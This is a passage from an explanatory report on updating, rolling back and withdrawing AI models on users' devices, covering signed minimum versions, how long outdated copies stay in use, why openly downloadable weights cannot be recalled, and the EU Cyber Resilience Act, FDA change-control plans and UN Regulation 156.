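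That works only for devices that can reach the publisher. For the others, the publisher can sign a minimum version number. During the release of version 6, the minimum is 5, so a device on which version 6 crashes can return to version 5 by itself, even offline, but not to version 4, which has a known weakness. The publisher raises the minimum to 6 only if version 5 turns out to have a serious weakness, and preferably after version 6 has proved stable.

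The difficult case is when version 5 has a weakness that attackers are using, and version 6 fixes it but crashes on some phones. The publisher could switch the filter off on those phones, or release a version 7 that keeps version 5's weights and adds a narrow fix outside them, such as a rule in the code that blocks the attackers' messages.

Old versions also have legitimate uses, such as research. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of connected products, lets manufacturers keep public archives of old software if they clearly warn users of the risks of running unsupported versions.

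### How long an outdated model remains in use

Withdrawing a model from the download server does not remove it from devices that already have it. If 10 million devices have the model and 20 percent of those that still have it update each day, the share not yet updated after t days is 0.8^t. After 14 days that is 4.4 percent, or 440,000 devices, and it takes 21 days to fall below 1 percent.

This is probably optimistic, because the last devices to update tend to be switched off, short of space or set to refuse updates. If 5 percent of devices never update and the rest follow the formula, 9.2 percent are still outdated after 14 days.

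A publisher can withdraw an update faster by sending the withdrawal separately from the replacement. A signed instruction to stop using version 6 is under a kilobyte, so a phone can receive it over a mobile connection long before it has Wi-Fi for a new 4 GB model. Until the new model arrives, the phone can use an earlier version it kept or do without the filter. But someone who controls the phone's connection can block this instruction too.

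### Openly downloadable weights cannot be recalled

Withdrawing or replacing a model on users' devices depends on an updater that the publisher controls. Google can replace or remove the model in Chrome, but a publisher cannot do the same to a GGUF file that someone has downloaded from a public site. Removing the file from the site only stops further downloads from there. After Hugging Face disabled the malicious repositories in November 2026, one of the models was still available from Ollama.

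The publisher of an open model usually does not know who has a copy or how many other models people have made from it. If Meta corrected a fault in one of its open models, the quantized files, merged models and adapters that volunteers had built on the old weights would still have the fault. Each of these has its own hash, so a list of withdrawn files would miss most of them.

| | Managed model, such as Gemini Nano in Chrome | Openly downloadable weights |
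|---|---|---|
| Release in stages | The publisher chooses which devices get it first | Anyone can download the file from the first day |
| Correct a fault | Devices download the replacement automatically | Each user has to hear of the fault and fetch a new file |
| Withdraw a model | The publisher can tell devices to delete it | Existing copies keep working |
| Return to an old version | Only if the publisher allows it | The user keeps the old file and loads it |

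The lack of control also has advantages for the user. Nobody can replace the model with a worse one or delete it in the middle of a task, as Chrome may do. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later with the same weights.

The publisher of open weights, however, cannot undo a release. If someone later finds an easy way around the model's refusals, the publisher can train a better version, but anyone who wants the old behaviour can keep the old file. Before release, publishers therefore have to find the faults that a staged rollout would otherwise reveal.

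### The rules where a faulty update is costly

Publishers of ordinary models mostly decide for themselves how carefully to release them. Three sets of rules limit that freedom.

| Rules | What they cover | Status in December 2026 | Does an update need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting duties apply, and most others begin on 11 December 2027 | Usually not, though a substantial change may need a new assessment |
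| US guidance on planned changes | Medical devices that use AI | Final since December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, but not binding | Not if the regulator has authorized the change in advance |
| UN Regulation 156 | Cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles | Applies to new vehicles in the EU, with the last date in July 2029 | Only if it affects something the authorities approved |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

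The Act covers browsers and operating systems, among other products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product has had to send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page adds that a final report is due within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. For severe incidents, the final report is due within a month. The duty covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that it continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them.

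Manufacturers do not have to repair a reported weakness until December 2027, according to *Get Ready* (2026), by the law firm Skadden. From then, they must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where appropriate, these updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The rule covers only security updates, so it does not settle the dispute over whether Chrome may download a model without asking the user.

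The Act was not written for model weights, and some of its requirements are hard to apply to them. Where technically feasible, a manufacturer must deliver security updates separately from new functions. It can fix a weakness in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model to remove one may also change unrelated answers. An adapter or a corrected chat template is closer to a separate security fix.

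A more directly relevant requirement is that manufacturers must protect stored data and programs from changes the user has not authorized, and report corruption, where their risk assessment shows a need. Weights are stored data, so a system that loads altered weights without checking them may be hard to justify after 2027. Under this wording, owners can still edit models on their own devices.

A manufacturer also has to correct, withdraw or recall a product that does not meet the security requirements. A model with a backdoor would probably fall under this rule, but one that has become less accurate probably would not. The Act also lets a manufacturer limit repairs to the latest version of its software if users can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware. A publisher whose next model needs a phone with 12 GB of memory could hardly rely on this for users whose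 phones have less.

An update can also change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one. Linklaters, discussing the draft guidance, says this depends on the product's purpose, its compliance and its risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the final guidance of 27 July 2026 made routine security fixes less likely to cause heavy compliance work. Retraining the scam filter on new scams would probably not count as a substantial change, but turning a model that summarizes pages into one that makes purchases might.

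The Act applies only to products supplied commercially, so it probably does not cover volunteers who share quantized models for free. It does cover a company that builds such a model into its app. The company must take care that the model does not weaken the app's security, and it must repair any vulnerability it finds in the model and report it to whoever maintains the model.

#### Medical devices in the United States

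In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change normally needs another review, so a manufacturer that regularly retrains its model would need repeated reviews. Under a December 2022 law, the manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

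The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For an app that assesses photos of moles for signs of cancer, the plan could include retraining the model on more photos or supporting a new phone camera, but not adding a new purpose, such as diagnosing infections.

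In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommends comparing each new model with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it only with the latest version could hide a gradual decline. If the plan allowed each update to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy, five updates could each pass and still take the app from 90 to 85 percent, a loss that comparison with the original would reveal.

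If a change does not meet the criteria in the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the change. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also explain how it will deliver updates, tell users about differences in performance and monitor the device in use. The guidance accepts plans under which devices in different hospitals adapt differently, if the manufacturer justifies each local change. This version drift is deliberate, and it means that each site's results have to be checked separately.

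#### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a software update management system, which the authorities audit. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists the dates for the EU. The regulation has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers issue updates that affect approved features after registration. It will apply to vehicles that several companies build in stages from July 2029.

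Vehicle manufacturers use an identification number to record which software versions belong to the approved configuration, and must assess whether each update affects the approval, according to itemis, a software company. New weights for a model that controls emergency braking would probably need this assessment just as new code would. In November 2025 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a proposal to revise the numbering rules, with no votes against, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarizes the proposal in *UN R156* (2025).

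When an update is sent over the air, the vehicle must also be in a safe state during installation, the manufacturer must inform the user, and a failed update must not leave the vehicle unable to drive. One way to meet the last condition is to keep the old software until the new version has started successfully, as AICore does with Gemini Nano.
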